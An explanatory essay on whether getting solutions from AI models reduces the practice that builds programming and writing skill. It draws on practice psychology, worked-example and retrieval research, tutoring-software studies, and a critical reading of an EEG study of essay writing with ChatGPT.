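# Learning by doing and AI-generated solutions: when AI use reduces the effort that builds a skill

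## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Learning by doing means acquiring a skill by doing the task oneself, including making and correcting errors. People learn to program, calculate and write largely in this way. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do many of the same tasks on request, so a learner can get a working program or a finished essay while doing very little of the work. Many programmers, teachers and researchers think that such a learner misses the practice that would have taught the skill.

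Suppose a programmer needs a script that downloads a few hundred files at once, and has to write it with a library (a package of ready-made code) that she has never used. She describes the job to an AI model, pastes in the code it returns and has a working script in ten minutes. A week later, one of the files disappears from the server. The script should skip that file, but it stops with most of the downloads unfinished, because when one of several tasks running side by side fails, the library cancels the others. If she had written the script by hand, she would probably have run into this rule on the first afternoon, spent half an hour working it out and remembered it. Now she can paste the new error into the model and may well get a good fix, but without the model she doesn't know where to look.

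The developer Bryan Braun describes something like the first half of this in *You can't fix a problem you don't understand* (2025). Braun's code had started to throw errors inside a larger service. An AI tool supplied a fix with a detailed explanation, and the errors went away, but even after reading the explanation, Braun couldn't say clearly why the fix worked. So Braun brought the error back and dug through the stack trace, the record of which functions were running when the program failed.

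### The premises

Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. Doing a task builds the skill of doing it.
2. People who take solutions from an AI do less of the task.
3. Nothing else about using the AI makes up for the practice they miss.
4. So they learn less than they would have learned without it.
5. The skill they fail to learn still matters.

The argument depends on the claim that doing a task teaches something that reading a finished answer does not, since a person who delegates the task still has the answer to read. This is slightly stronger than the claim that practice helps, which almost nobody denies. The evidence on this comes from psychologists' experiments on practice, most of them older than LLMs.

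The claim that people do less of a task when an AI supplies solutions is about behavior, so researchers can check it with activity logs, screen recordings and timings. Whether it holds depends on how people use the AI. In delegation, they have the AI produce the solution and use it with little or no work of their own. In explanation-seeking use, they ask for concepts or hints while doing the task themselves. The finished product doesn't show which kind of use occurred. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of competitive programmers, Yao (2026) points out that two people can turn in the same AI-assisted output but differ in the skill they have acquired. Better models probably also lead people to do less. Users learn something when they have to notice and fix obviously broken output, and *Don't outsource the struggle* points out that good-enough output removes even that chance to learn.

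The claim that nothing makes up for the lost practice is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because it rules out any compensating benefit and there are many candidates. A model can explain a concept when the learner is confused about it. It can help a beginner get past an installation error that would have taken an evening to fix and taught nothing. It may also free up time for more practice problems, or help someone continue who would otherwise have given up. Nobody can work out the net effect of these gains and losses by reasoning alone, so the practical way to test the claim is to let people learn with AI and measure how much they know at the end.

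The three claims above imply that AI users learn less, and experimenters can measure directly whether they do. If people with AI access end up knowing more, at least one of the three claims is false in that setting, although the scores alone won't show which. If they end up knowing less, the result fits the argument but doesn't confirm it, because boredom or distraction by the chat window could also explain it.

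No learning experiment can settle whether the missing skill matters. That depends on how often people have to work without the AI or catch its mistakes, and partly on what they value. Some critics reply that certain skills are simply obsolete. One answer is that people still need some skills to supervise AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment with programmers, Shen and Tamkin (2026) examine how AI help affects those skills. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, singles out debugging in its account of the experiment, because somebody has to detect when AI-written code is wrong and understand why it fails.

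### How programmers put it

Programmers were making this argument from their own experience when there were still few experiments. In *The Learning Loop and LLMs* (2025), an essay published on the website of the software author Martin Fowler, Unmesh Joshi contrasts programming with an assembly line, where a few experts design the product and less specialized workers carry out the plan. Joshi thinks software has never worked like this, because people find out what the design should be by building it, so nobody can complete the design before the implementation. Programmers therefore learn in a loop, which Joshi describes as observing, experimenting and applying what one has learned. An LLM is useful for getting started, with setup and routine code. It can also produce a perfect solution in seconds, but, Joshi writes, "it cannot give you the experience you gain from the struggle". Lacking that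 experience becomes a problem when requirements depart from the standard patterns, a point that the daily.dev summary of the essay calls a maintenance cliff.

If Joshi is right about design, delegating the code means delegating the discovery of what to build, which is a bigger loss than forgetting some syntax. This claim is specific to software and wouldn't apply to a pupil doing long division, where the method is known in advance.

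The engineer Addy Osmani is more concerned with habit. In *Don't Outsource the Learning* (2026), Osmani describes a default loop in which a programmer pastes in an error message, receives a fix, sees the symptom vanish and ships the code. The bug is gone, but the programmer's mental model of the system "doesn't move". No single round does noticeable harm, so people keep doing it, and the tools encourage the habit because their makers tune them to close tasks. Osmani uses these tools daily, has shipped more with them than before, and is happy to delegate boilerplate and throwaway scripts. But Osmani argues that pure delegation fails when something breaks, when the model gives a wrong answer confidently, when the underlying frameworks change, or when the problem is unusual. Osmani proposes treating shipping and learning as separate metrics, though managers will ask only about shipping.

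Osmani's remedies include writing down a guess about the cause of a problem before asking AI for a fix, and asking for an explanation before asking for code. If these work, some ways of using AI do make up for the missed practice. Osmani accepts that nothing makes up for it in the default loop, but rejects this as a general claim about AI use.

Chris Eidhof, who teaches programming, describes a case in *Learning in the age of LLMs*. Eidhof had wanted for years to build a static analyzer, a program that inspects other programs' code without running it, and expected it to take months. A friend built one in a few days using several coding agents, AI systems that write and edit a project's files themselves. It was impressive until parts of it became too complicated to make progress on, and the friend threw it away and started again. They went through this three times, with better results each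 time. Eventually they realized that their algorithm was walking through the structure of the code many times when a single pass would do. It helped to sit down together without an LLM and write a few sample implementations by hand. Progress was extremely slow, but they came away understanding the problem much better. Eidhof had also tried using the LLM as a teacher, with exercises and questions, which helped but didn't make a big difference.

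The story doesn't isolate the cause. Before the two of them started working by hand, they had watched three versions fail, which must have taught them something, and there was no second pair who kept using the agents for comparison. Eidhof also says that one benefit of working by hand is that they now know how to prompt the LLM, so part of the skill they were building was directing an AI.

Most testimony of this kind has the same gap: it doesn't show how much the person would have learned without AI. *Learning Less by Doing More* describes its writer's attempt to learn web development by building a personal website with agentic tools. The site mostly works and has its own search engine, but the writer knows very little about the code. Coding it by hand might have taught the writer a lot, or the project might have stalled in the second week.

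The worry applies to writing as well as code. Martin Fowler (2026) says in *Recent Changes* that writing takes a lot of practice and that "surrendering to an LLM will undermine any progress". Fowler often begins an essay without really understanding its subject, and comes to understand it by struggling with the words.

### With the AI and without it

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from treating two measurements as one. Assisted performance is how well a person does with the AI available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does without it. In both weeks, the programmer with the download script had excellent assisted performance but almost no unassisted performance with that library.

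Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, expresses the distinction in symbols. Y is the immediate output, such as the finished code. K₀ is what the person can do unaided at the start, and K₁ is what they can do unaided after a period of using the tool. Learning is the change, K₁ − K₀. Fan wants K₁ to cover retention (what is left after a delay) and transfer (success on new problems of the same kind). The definitions don't tie Y to K₁ − K₀, and a tool can raise one while lowering the other.

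Researchers have not always distinguished students' performance with AI from what they learn. *The Wrong Test* (2026) examines a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Deng and colleagues, which reported large gains in performance from ChatGPT. Of the 51 studies it pooled for that estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT during the test, 33 didn't report whether they allowed it, and only nine clearly prohibited it. The average may therefore largely measure ChatGPT's performance rather than students' learning.

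### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling means losing a skill one already had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes it as atrophy through disuse, in which each act of delegation may be reasonable but together they erode the skill. Medical writers use "never-skilling" to mean never acquiring the skill in the first place. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing these two terms together with a third, "mis-skilling", which means picking up distorted habits from wrong AI output.

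The argument about learning by doing is mainly about never acquiring a skill. It applies to professionals as well as students, because Fan uses "formed" and "still forming" to describe a person's position in a particular domain. A professional with ten years of experience is a beginner again when using an unfamiliar library. Our programmer may likewise have been an expert in other areas but a beginner with the thing that broke.

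Losing a skill is easier to detect than never having learned it. A doctor who has lost a skill does worse than on earlier assessments. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the most visible of these failures and, in principle, the most straightforward to treat, by restoring the practice. Someone who never learned the skill has no earlier score for comparison, so the harm can be detected only by comparing that person with similar people who learned without the AI.

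### Minutes, and what each minute teaches

AI use could reduce learning in two ways, and it helps to write them as a product:

amount learned = time on task × learning per minute

Time on task is how long the learner works. Suppose the download script takes 40 minutes by hand and 10 with AI. To learn as much in the shorter session, the programmer would have to learn four times as much per minute. That's unlikely if she spends the time pasting code, but less so if she spends it reading a clear explanation of the library's rules. She could also use the 30 minutes she saved to write three more scripts with AI. Her time on task would then be the same as before, and any difference in learning would depend on how much she learns per minute with the AI.

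The formula is crude because it treats all minutes alike, though twenty minutes spent hunting for a missing bracket may teach almost nothing. But it helps explain why records showing that students now finish their homework in half the time do not by themselves show that they learn less, since they may be learning more per minute. If students are losing practice time, a teacher can set more problems, but more problems of the same kind will do little good if students are learning less per minute. An experiment in which everyone works for the same fixed time can detect only a change in learning per minute.

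### How an experiment can test the conclusion

Simply comparing people who use AI with people who don't cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the two groups already differ. Students may turn to AI because they are struggling or because they are keen, and either way their later scores will reflect that difference as well as the AI.

In a randomized experiment, the researcher assigns each participant by chance either to a group that gets the AI or to a control group that works without it. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. Both groups then take the same test without AI, and the difference between their average scores estimates the effect of access to the AI. That estimate depends on what the control group has instead, since it is harder to outscore people who had a textbook and a search engine than people who had no help.

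Tests use different scales, so researchers convert the difference between two groups' average scores into an effect size in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose the control group averages 70 points and the AI group 64, and the standard deviation in each group is 15. The effect size is (64 − 70) / 15 = −0.4 SD. If the standard deviation were 6, the same six-point gap would be an effect size of −1 SD. Cohen's d, which many papers report, is one version of this calculation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.4 SD means that the average member of the control group scores higher than about two thirds of the AI group.

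Chance can still distort results from small groups. With 25 people in each group, an estimate of −0.4 SD has a margin of error of nearly 0.6 SD in either direction, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate. With 250 in each group, the margin is less than 0.2 SD.

Experimenters can randomly assign who gets the AI and whether it gives answers or hints, but participants decide how much of the thinking to do themselves. A person can use a hint lazily or check a full answer line by line. In the evidence that Fan reviewed, three experiments randomized the kind of help the AI gave, and none randomized how much of the mental work the learner did. So when a study reports that people in its AI group who delegated the work learned less than those who asked for explanations, that comparison is not randomized, and the people who asked for explanations may have been better learners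 to begin with.

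## What psychology says about practice, difficulty and help

Psychologists have studied practice mostly with puzzles, word lists and school algebra. Their studies provide good evidence that doing a task builds skill at it. They disagree much more about whether reading someone else's solution builds skill as well as doing the task, and this seems to depend on how much the learner already knows.

### How doing turns into skill

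In 1979 Yuichiro Anzai and Herbert Simon published *The Theory of Learning by Doing*, which is based on a recording of one woman thinking aloud as she solved a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi. Five disks of different sizes sit in a stack on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. She went through four strategies in about 90 minutes, without being taught.

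VanLehn (1989), in *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies*, reanalyzed the recording line by line. At first the learner considered only the disks she could move right away, using rules of thumb such as not moving the same disk twice in a row. She gave up after 11 moves and correctly worked out that her first move had been the mistake. She then started with the opposite move and solved the puzzle, this time naming goals for particular disks as she went. Next she practiced on smaller versions, starting with a single disk. By then she was planning backward from the largest disk ("3 will have to go to C first") and working out which smaller ones had to move out of its way. In a last attempt, made only because the experimenter asked for it, she was thinking about whole stacks of disks instead of single ones.

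Most of the improvement in her method came after she had solved the puzzle. It shows up only in what she said, because all her moves except the first of the session were optimal. She kept going because the instructions had asked her to find a good procedure as well as a solution. VanLehn counts 11 times when she put the puzzle aside to work on her method, sometimes by running small experiments. A programmer who accepts a working script from an AI model stops at the point where this woman had a solution but had yet to do most of her learning.

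Anzai and Simon also wrote a computer model that went through the same strategies. The model records its recent reasoning and searches that record for patterns. It builds rules against repeating moves that led to a bad position and rules in favor of moves that led to a good one. It also merges recurring sequences into single steps. If people likewise learn from a record of their own attempts, someone who gets the solution from elsewhere has no such record to learn from.

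One person solving one puzzle can't establish that. VanLehn notes that three later programs reproduced some or all of the solver's changes of strategy by quite different mechanisms, so the match between model and person is weak evidence of how she was thinking. VanLehn also found that she wasn't always stuck when she learned something new, whereas much of the writing about AI and skill treats the struggle itself as what teaches. Neth and Payne (2002), in *Thinking by Doing*, credit Anzai and Simon with a major breakthrough. In their own work with the Tower of Hanoi, however, they found that people made moves to help themselves plan, and they found no evidence that people made moves in order to learn.

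In the early 1980s, the psychologist John Anderson gave a more general account, called knowledge compilation. A learner begins with facts that she can state in words. Suppose the programmer with the download script has read in the manual that one failed task cancels the others. The first time she writes such a script, she has to recall that sentence, hold it in mind and work out what it means for her code, which is slow and easy to get wrong. Each time she uses the fact, she builds a more specific rule of the form "if I am starting several downloads at once, then catch errors inside each one". Anderson calls this step proceduralization. In a further step, composition, rules that regularly follow one another combine into one. After enough scripts, she writes the error handling without thinking about the manual, and may even find it hard to state the rule.

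If that is how it works, people acquire skills that are fairly specific to what they practiced. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) cites an experiment by Kessler with the programming language LISP. Some participants practiced working out what a given piece of code would produce, and others practiced writing code to produce a given result. Each group was much better at the task it had practiced. Pennington and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same asymmetry, but also some transfer to the other task. So a person who has AI write her code and carefully reads the result is mainly practicing reading. That is less of a loss if her job will consist of checking AI-written code than if she will ever have to write code herself.

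Anderson and colleagues describe a rival to the view that practice works by building rules. In Gordon Logan's theory, people start with a general procedure, memorize the specific problems they solve, and get faster because they can increasingly just remember the answer. This theory seems more favorable to learning by reading solutions, since people can in principle memorize a solution no matter who produced it.

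### The practice curve

Practice makes people faster, with large gains early and small ones later. The traditional formula for this is the power law of practice:

T = a·N^(−b)

Here T is the time the Nth problem takes, a is the time the first problem takes, and b sets how quickly the learner improves. Every doubling of practice cuts the time by the same proportion, which is about 24 percent if b is 0.4.

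Suppose a learner takes 20 minutes to solve the first problem of a given kind, so a = 20, and suppose b = 0.4. These numbers are invented, as is the assumption in the table's last row that reading a delegated solution gives half as much practice as solving the problem.

| What the learner does with ten problems | Practice (N) | Time per problem without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Solves all ten | 10 | 8.0 minutes |
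| Solves two, delegates eight without reading | 2 | 15.2 minutes |
| Solves two, delegates eight and reads each solution | 6 | 9.8 minutes |

The learner who delegated eight problems without reading the answers takes nearly twice as long as the one who solved every problem. Reading the answers removes most of that difference.

But the learners also spent very different amounts of time. According to the curve, solving ten problems takes about 114 minutes in total, and solving two takes about 35. If reading a solution takes three minutes, the learner who read eight of them finished in under an hour. Suppose she uses the remaining time to read 18 more. If reading a solution is worth half as much practice as solving a problem, she now has the equivalent of 15 solved problems and needs about 6.8 minutes per problem, less than the learner who solved all ten. If reading is worth only a tenth as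 much as solving, the same 26 solutions leave her at 10.9 minutes. The whole argument about delegation could depend on this fraction, which surely varies between people and between kinds of problem.

How much improvement a person gives up by delegating also depends on when in their training they do it. On the same invented curve, someone who has already solved 200 problems and delegates the next eight gives up an improvement of about two seconds per problem. An experienced engineer can therefore delegate boilerplate code and lose almost no skill, while a student who delegates the first exercises of a course misses the practice that would have improved their skill fastest.

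Psychologists have long argued about whether this is the right formula. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that a power curve fitted better than an exponential one in all 15 experiments they examined. But they had averaged across participants, and Evans, Brown and colleagues explain in *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) why that can mislead. If several people each follow an exponential curve at a different speed, the average falls steeply at first because everyone is improving. Later, only the slow learners are still improving, so the average levels off gradually and has the long tail of a power curve, even though no individual's curve does. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes simulations that produced the same effect. When Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted each person separately in 2000, using 17 data sets, the exponential curve fitted better in most cases.

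On an exponential curve, each problem yields a fixed share of the improvement still possible. On a power curve, that share shrinks with practice. Evans and colleagues reanalyzed the same 17 data sets and one more, and found that a third curve fit best in a clear majority of the tasks. On this curve, improvement is slow at first and then follows the exponential curve. The slow start may occur partly because people begin with a laborious method and switch to a quicker one later. A learner who delegates during this early period would notice hardly any loss, because practice wasn't yet making her visibly faster, but she would also be delaying the switch.

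On any of these curves, the learner who solved two problems and ignored the rest would have improved more by continuing, though the curves differ on how much each further problem would help. They all describe speed, often on small tasks like mental arithmetic or searching a display, so they may not apply to a week of programming. Evans and colleagues also mention an old finding that plateaus in practice curves tend to disappear when people can rest and when the instructions give them the best strategy at the outset. This supports the other side of the debate, because it suggests that being told how to do something can make the practice that follows more productive.

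### Producing an answer and reading one

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested whether the common belief in learning by doing had solid evidence behind it by comparing how well people remember words they produce and words they read. In the last of their five experiments, 24 students at the University of Toronto went through 66 pairs of rhyming words, such as "save" and "cave". On half of the cards they saw both words and read them aloud. On the other half they saw only the first letter of the second word and had to come up with the word themselves. They had four seconds per card either way. Students then tried to fill in one word of each pair when shown the other. Over five rounds, they recalled 68 percent of the second words they had produced and 61 percent of those they had read. Producing the second word made almost no difference to how often they recalled the first,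 which they had always read (53 against 51 percent).

That advantage appeared in all five experiments, but it doesn't show that reading teaches nothing. The task was also very easy. The students already knew the word "cave" and only had to remember that it had been on the list. They almost always produced the right word, whereas people debugging a program fail often.

The case for effort is stronger when the test comes later. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 students a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group read it repeatedly in four study periods. A second group had three study periods, then wrote down everything they could remember on a blank sheet. A third had one study period, then took this recall test three times. Nobody got feedback on these tests. The students then rated how well they expected to remember the passage in a week, and took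 a final test either five minutes or one week later.

| Session | Times the passage was read | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after 1 week | Expected memory (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four study periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Three study periods, one test | 10.3 | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| One study period, three tests | 3.4 | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

Rereading looks like the best method after five minutes, but after a week it is clearly the worst, more than 1.2 SD behind the group that took three tests. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because test periods lasted ten minutes and study periods five, so students who took more tests also spent more time on the passage. But in an earlier experiment with 120 students, Roediger and Karpicke made the periods equally long, and after a week students still remembered more of the tested material (56 percent) than of the reread material (42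 percent).

The reversal suggests that the timing of the test matters in studies of AI and learning. A test at the end of the session could show no harm from reading ready-made answers, or even a benefit, and a test a week later could show harm. As the ratings in the last column show, the students who would remember least were the most confident, probably because a passage feels familiar after fourteen readings. A programmer who has read a clear explanation of a fix may have the same feeling.

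Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before AI. In *Learning versus performance* (2015), Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork trace the distinction to early research on animals and motor skills, which found that learning could occur with no visible change in performance.

A desirable difficulty, in Bjork's terminology, is a condition that makes practice harder and slower but improves later retention or transfer. Bjork and Bjork (2011) give examples in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, including spacing out study sessions, mixing different kinds of problem, and testing oneself instead of rereading. In *Introducing Desirable Difficulties into Practice and Instruction* (2023), they add that these conditions conflict with learners' and teachers' sense of what works. People tend to judge a method by how smoothly it goes. If they judge AI tools the same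 way, they will prefer the uses that teach them least.

Harder practice is not always better. Bjork (2016) writes in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* that having to generate a procedure helps learners only if they have the knowledge and cues to succeed, and that it is an undesirable difficulty if they don't. A problem that a beginner has no idea how to start is probably undesirable in this sense.

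### When studying solutions works better

There is a good deal of evidence that trying to solve problems is a poor way for beginners to learn. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper reported a series of experiments in which students rearranged algebraic equations to isolate one letter. In one experiment, the problems came in pairs. Some students studied a worked example, which showed the full solution to the first problem, and then solved the second themselves, while the others solved both. The students with worked examples finished the training in roughly a sixth of the time, and on a test afterward they solved similar problems faster and with no more errors. The examples gave no advantage on test problems with a different structure.

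Performing equally well in a sixth of the time would already have been a striking result. By the time-on-task formula, these students learned several times as much per minute. For a learner with a fixed number of hours, this faster learning could easily outweigh the loss of practice.

Sweller's explanation is cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. A beginner who doesn't recognize the type of problem has to compare where she is with where she wants to be, look for a step that reduces the difference, and keep track of the subgoals this creates. She may well reach the answer, but the search leaves her little attention for noticing what kind of problem it was and which step mattered, and she would need to know both next time. Someone studying a worked example doesn't have to search and can focus on the steps.

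This seems to conflict with Anzai and Simon's study, whose participant learned a great deal from this kind of search. Both may be right. The participant was solving the Tower of Hanoi, which has only a couple of easily remembered rules, and she was free to restart with a smaller puzzle. A person learning a new programming library has to deal with dozens of unfamiliar names and conventions while also solving the problem.

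The worked-example results also conflict with the findings on retrieval practice. Tamara van Gog and Liesbeth Kester tested this directly in 2012 by having 40 students learn a problem-solving skill. Half only studied worked examples. The other half studied an example and then solved a similar problem, twice, which ought to help if retrieval practice works for problem solving as it does for prose. The groups did equally well after five minutes, but after a week the students who had only studied examples were ahead. With 20 people per group, the study is far from decisive, but its result is the opposite of the one found with the passage about sea otters, so we shouldn't assume that results about remembering text also apply to solving problems.

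The advantage of worked examples fades as people learn, and can turn into a disadvantage. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues call this the expertise reversal effect. In a 2001 study, they trained apprentices in a technical trade and compared worked examples with problem solving. Inexperienced apprentices did better with the examples, but as they gained experience the gap closed, and then problem solving worked better. The explanation again involves working memory. A person who already knows the method learns nothing new from a full solution, but still has to read it and compare it with what she knows, when she could be practicing.

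So the practice curve needs a correction at its start, because the first problems are the most valuable ones to solve only if the learner can solve them. A beginner who stares at the first exercise for 40 minutes and gives up hasn't moved along the curve, and would have learned more by studying a solution. Slightly more advanced learners, who could have solved the problem with some effort, stand to lose the most from ready-made solutions.

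A programmer can use an AI model much as Sweller and Cooper's students used their booklets, by asking for code that solves a problem, studying it and then writing the next solution herself. But the researchers arranged for their students to study the examples. The students had nothing else to do with each example, they knew a similar problem was coming, and a teacher had picked the examples to show the method clearly. Someone who asks for a script because she needs some files downloaded has no such reason to read it closely, and she can ask again when she needs another script.

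### The assistance dilemma

Giving learners more help keeps them from floundering, but it also takes away their chance to work things out. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this the assistance dilemma in 2007. They had spent years building Cognitive Tutors, programs that check each step of a student's work on a mathematics problem and offer hints. Students can quickly take in accurate information from the tutor without thinking much about it. If the tutor withholds that information, they have to think, but they also make errors, waste time and sometimes give up. Koedinger and Aleven thought that nobody yet had a theory precise enough to predict when to give help and when to withhold it.

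Their tutors let students decide when to ask for a hint. The first hint was general, such as a reminder of which theorem might apply. Each further request brought a more specific hint, and the last one gave the answer. The designers expected students to stop asking once they could continue on their own. But when Aleven and Koedinger examined the logs of a geometry tutor in 2000, they found that students who asked for help usually clicked through to the final hint, often too quickly to have read the earlier ones.

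Researchers call this hint abuse. It is one form of what Ryan Baker and colleagues call gaming the system, which also includes entering guesses until the software accepts one. In 2004, Baker's team observed students in mathematics classes that used a Cognitive Tutor. Gaming took up only a small part of class time, but students who frequently gamed the system scored substantially lower on a later test than students who never did, even after accounting for what they knew at the start. No other off-task behavior, such as chatting, was linked nearly as strongly to poor results. The students weren't randomly assigned to game the system, so some of the difference may come from whatever led them to do it, such as finding the lesson hopeless.

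Even the final hint, which gave the answer, could help students learn if they studied it instead of using it to skip the problem. In 2008, Benjamin Shih, Koedinger and Richard Scheines used tutor logs to examine how long students paused after seeing the answer. Those who paused longer tended to learn more, and the researchers suggested that these students were treating the answer as a worked example and explaining it to themselves.

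An ordinary chatbot makes it much easier to go straight to the answer than these tutors did, because the student doesn't have to click past hints or try anything first. Guided tutors, which are AI systems set up to give hints and withhold full answers, restore some of those barriers.

### What this predicts for AI use

A person who delegates a problem and makes no real effort to understand the solution gets neither the practice nor the benefit of a worked example. They should do worse on a later unassisted test than someone who solved the problem themselves. The difference should be larger if the test comes after a week rather than five minutes, and if it requires writing code rather than reading it. It should be greatest for people who could have solved the problem with some effort. It should be close to zero for experts, who have little left to learn from one more problem, and it may also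 be small for complete beginners, many of whom would have got stuck without help and learned little.

A beginner who studies the AI's solution and then tries a similar problem on her own might learn as much as she would have by solving every problem herself, and in less time. That advantage should disappear as she gets better.

Explanation-seeking use should do less harm than delegation at any level and will often help. If the programmer asks what happens to the other downloads when one fails, and then writes the error handling herself, she skips only the search for a fact. But the effect depends on what she asks and when. If she has met the rule before and asks again without first trying to remember it, she reads the answer instead of recalling it. Roediger and Karpicke's students who reread instead of recalling remembered much less after a week. She may also become overconfident, as they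 did. And a series of requests for help can end with the answer itself, as it did for the geometry students.

Because there are theories on both sides, researchers can explain either result after the fact. If AI users learn less, they missed the practice, and if they learn more, they were studying worked examples. To avoid this, researchers need to know what people did with the solutions and how much they knew beforehand. If people who pasted in solutions without reading them did as well on their own a week later as equally able people who had solved the problems, that would be hard to reconcile with any of this work, because it would mean that solving the problems had not taught people much.

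## Whether people put in less effort when they use AI

Delegating a whole task to AI reduces effort almost by definition, since someone who pastes in a finished essay has done less writing than someone who composed one. It's less clear how often people use AI this way, and whether they put the effort they save into another part of the task. A student who lets the model write her introduction might use the time to think harder about her argument or to do something unrelated.

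Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work a task demands. In principle, the amount offloaded is the effort the task requires without the aid minus the effort it requires with it. But nobody can measure mental effort directly, so researchers use indirect measures. They can ask people how hard they worked, which is easy but relies on memory and on what people mean by "hard". They can record brain activity, which doesn't rely on memory but is difficult to interpret. Researchers have also tracked people's pupils and heart rate while they coded.

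Researchers can also measure how long people spend on a task. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software in which, after ChatGPT's release, study time fell sharply on the problems that AI could most easily do. Such records don't show what students were thinking about while they studied.

### Brain recordings during essay writing

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the MIT Media Lab, recorded the brain activity of 54 people, mostly students at universities around Boston, as they wrote essays on prompts from the SAT, an American college admission test. The researchers randomly assigned 18 people to each of three groups. One group could use only ChatGPT, one could search the web but not use AI, and one had no tools. Each person wrote one essay in each of three sessions and stayed in the same group throughout.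 Each essay had a limit of 20 minutes, so everyone spent much the same time on the task.

The most direct evidence on whether people put in less effort is what they asked ChatGPT to do, which was most often to write an essay. The researchers describe the group's work by the third session as low effort and mostly copied and pasted. But some participants delegated much less. One used ChatGPT to check grammar and said everything else "came from the brain", and three used it only to translate.

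All participants wore a headset with 32 electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage changes at the scalp. From these signals, the researchers estimated connectivity, which is roughly how well activity at one electrode predicts activity at another a moment later. They did this for 1,024 electrode pairings, separately for slower and faster brain rhythms, and counted the connections that differed significantly between groups. In the theta rhythm (4 to 8 cycles per second), which tends to strengthen when people have to hold more in working memory, 65 connections were stronger in the group without tools and 29 were stronger in the ChatGPT group. In the alpha rhythm (8 to 12 cycles per second), the counts were 79 and 42. They concluded that connectivity fell as outside help increased, with the search group in the middle.

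The theta total did not always fall as people had more help. When the researchers compared ChatGPT users directly with the search group, the ChatGPT users had more help but a higher total (0.920 against 0.826). The paper also states that no theta connection was stronger in the ChatGPT group than in the group without tools, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 29.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their comment on the paper, calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but 54 people is still not many. They also couldn't work out how the researchers had corrected for making so many comparisons. Without a correction, about 51 of 1,024 comparisons would come out significant at the usual 5 percent threshold even if the groups didn't differ. Kosmyna and colleagues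 say they adjusted for this but give few details. False positives should favor each group equally often, so they don't easily explain a split of 65 to 29. But neighboring electrodes pick up much the same signal, and a few unusual people could shift the results for many connections at once.

After each session, the researchers also asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written.

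| Correct quotations, out of 18 people | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| Web search | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| No tools | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In the first session, no ChatGPT user could quote a sentence from their own essay. From the second session on, people knew the question was coming, and most ChatGPT users managed it. The remaining gap of four people in session 3 could easily be chance. So they could remember their essays, but in the first session they hadn't taken in the words, probably because they hadn't chosen many of them. I put more weight on this than on the connectivity counts as evidence of lower effort, though Stanković and colleagues object that reciting one sentence is a poor test of whether somebody understood the essay. They also point out that the search group quoted about as well as the group without tools, so using an outside aid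 didn't in itself do any harm.

### The session in which people switched

Eighteen people came back for an optional fourth session, and the researchers switched their tools without warning. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without help, and nine who had written without help now used ChatGPT. All chose a topic they had already written about. The paper's subtitle refers to "cognitive debt", and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes this use of the term as a decline in a person's mental engagement and skills. Only the switch could show whether such a decline lasts after people stop using ChatGPT.

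The former ChatGPT users had weaker alpha connectivity than the group without tools had in its second and third sessions, and weaker beta connectivity than that group had in its third. But they were writing without help for the first time in the study, and their connectivity was higher than that group's in its first session. If that group's connectivity rose after session 1 because it had practiced writing unaided, session 1 is the fair comparison, and the former ChatGPT users don't look less engaged. If it rose because people got used to the headset and the routine, the later sessions are the fair comparison, and the former ChatGPT users do look less engaged. We can't tell which explanation is right because the researchers had nobody write a fourth essay under the same condition as before.

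The quotation results are also unclear because the paper contradicts itself, as Stanković and colleagues noticed. According to the results section, seven of the nine people now writing without help quoted correctly, compared with one of the nine now using ChatGPT. The discussion reports the opposite. If the results section is right, quoting depends on the tool a person has just used, and earlier ChatGPT use had no visible after-effect. The discussion's version would mean that the harm from ChatGPT lasted after people stopped using it.

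The people who switched to ChatGPT had higher connectivity than the ChatGPT group had shown in any earlier session. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the neuroscientist Adam Green calls this the opposite of what one might expect. He notes that rewriting an essay on a familiar topic may draw on different mental resources from writing a new one. Kosmyna suggests that it may matter when learners start using AI, which fits the idea that people get more out of a solution after trying the problem themselves. This evidence is tentative because it comes from only nine people.

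### Why lower connectivity isn't lost learning

Even if a much larger study confirmed that people have weaker brain connectivity when they write with ChatGPT, that wouldn't show that they learn less. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It can be a sign of deep engagement, but also of inefficient thinking or of being overwhelmed.

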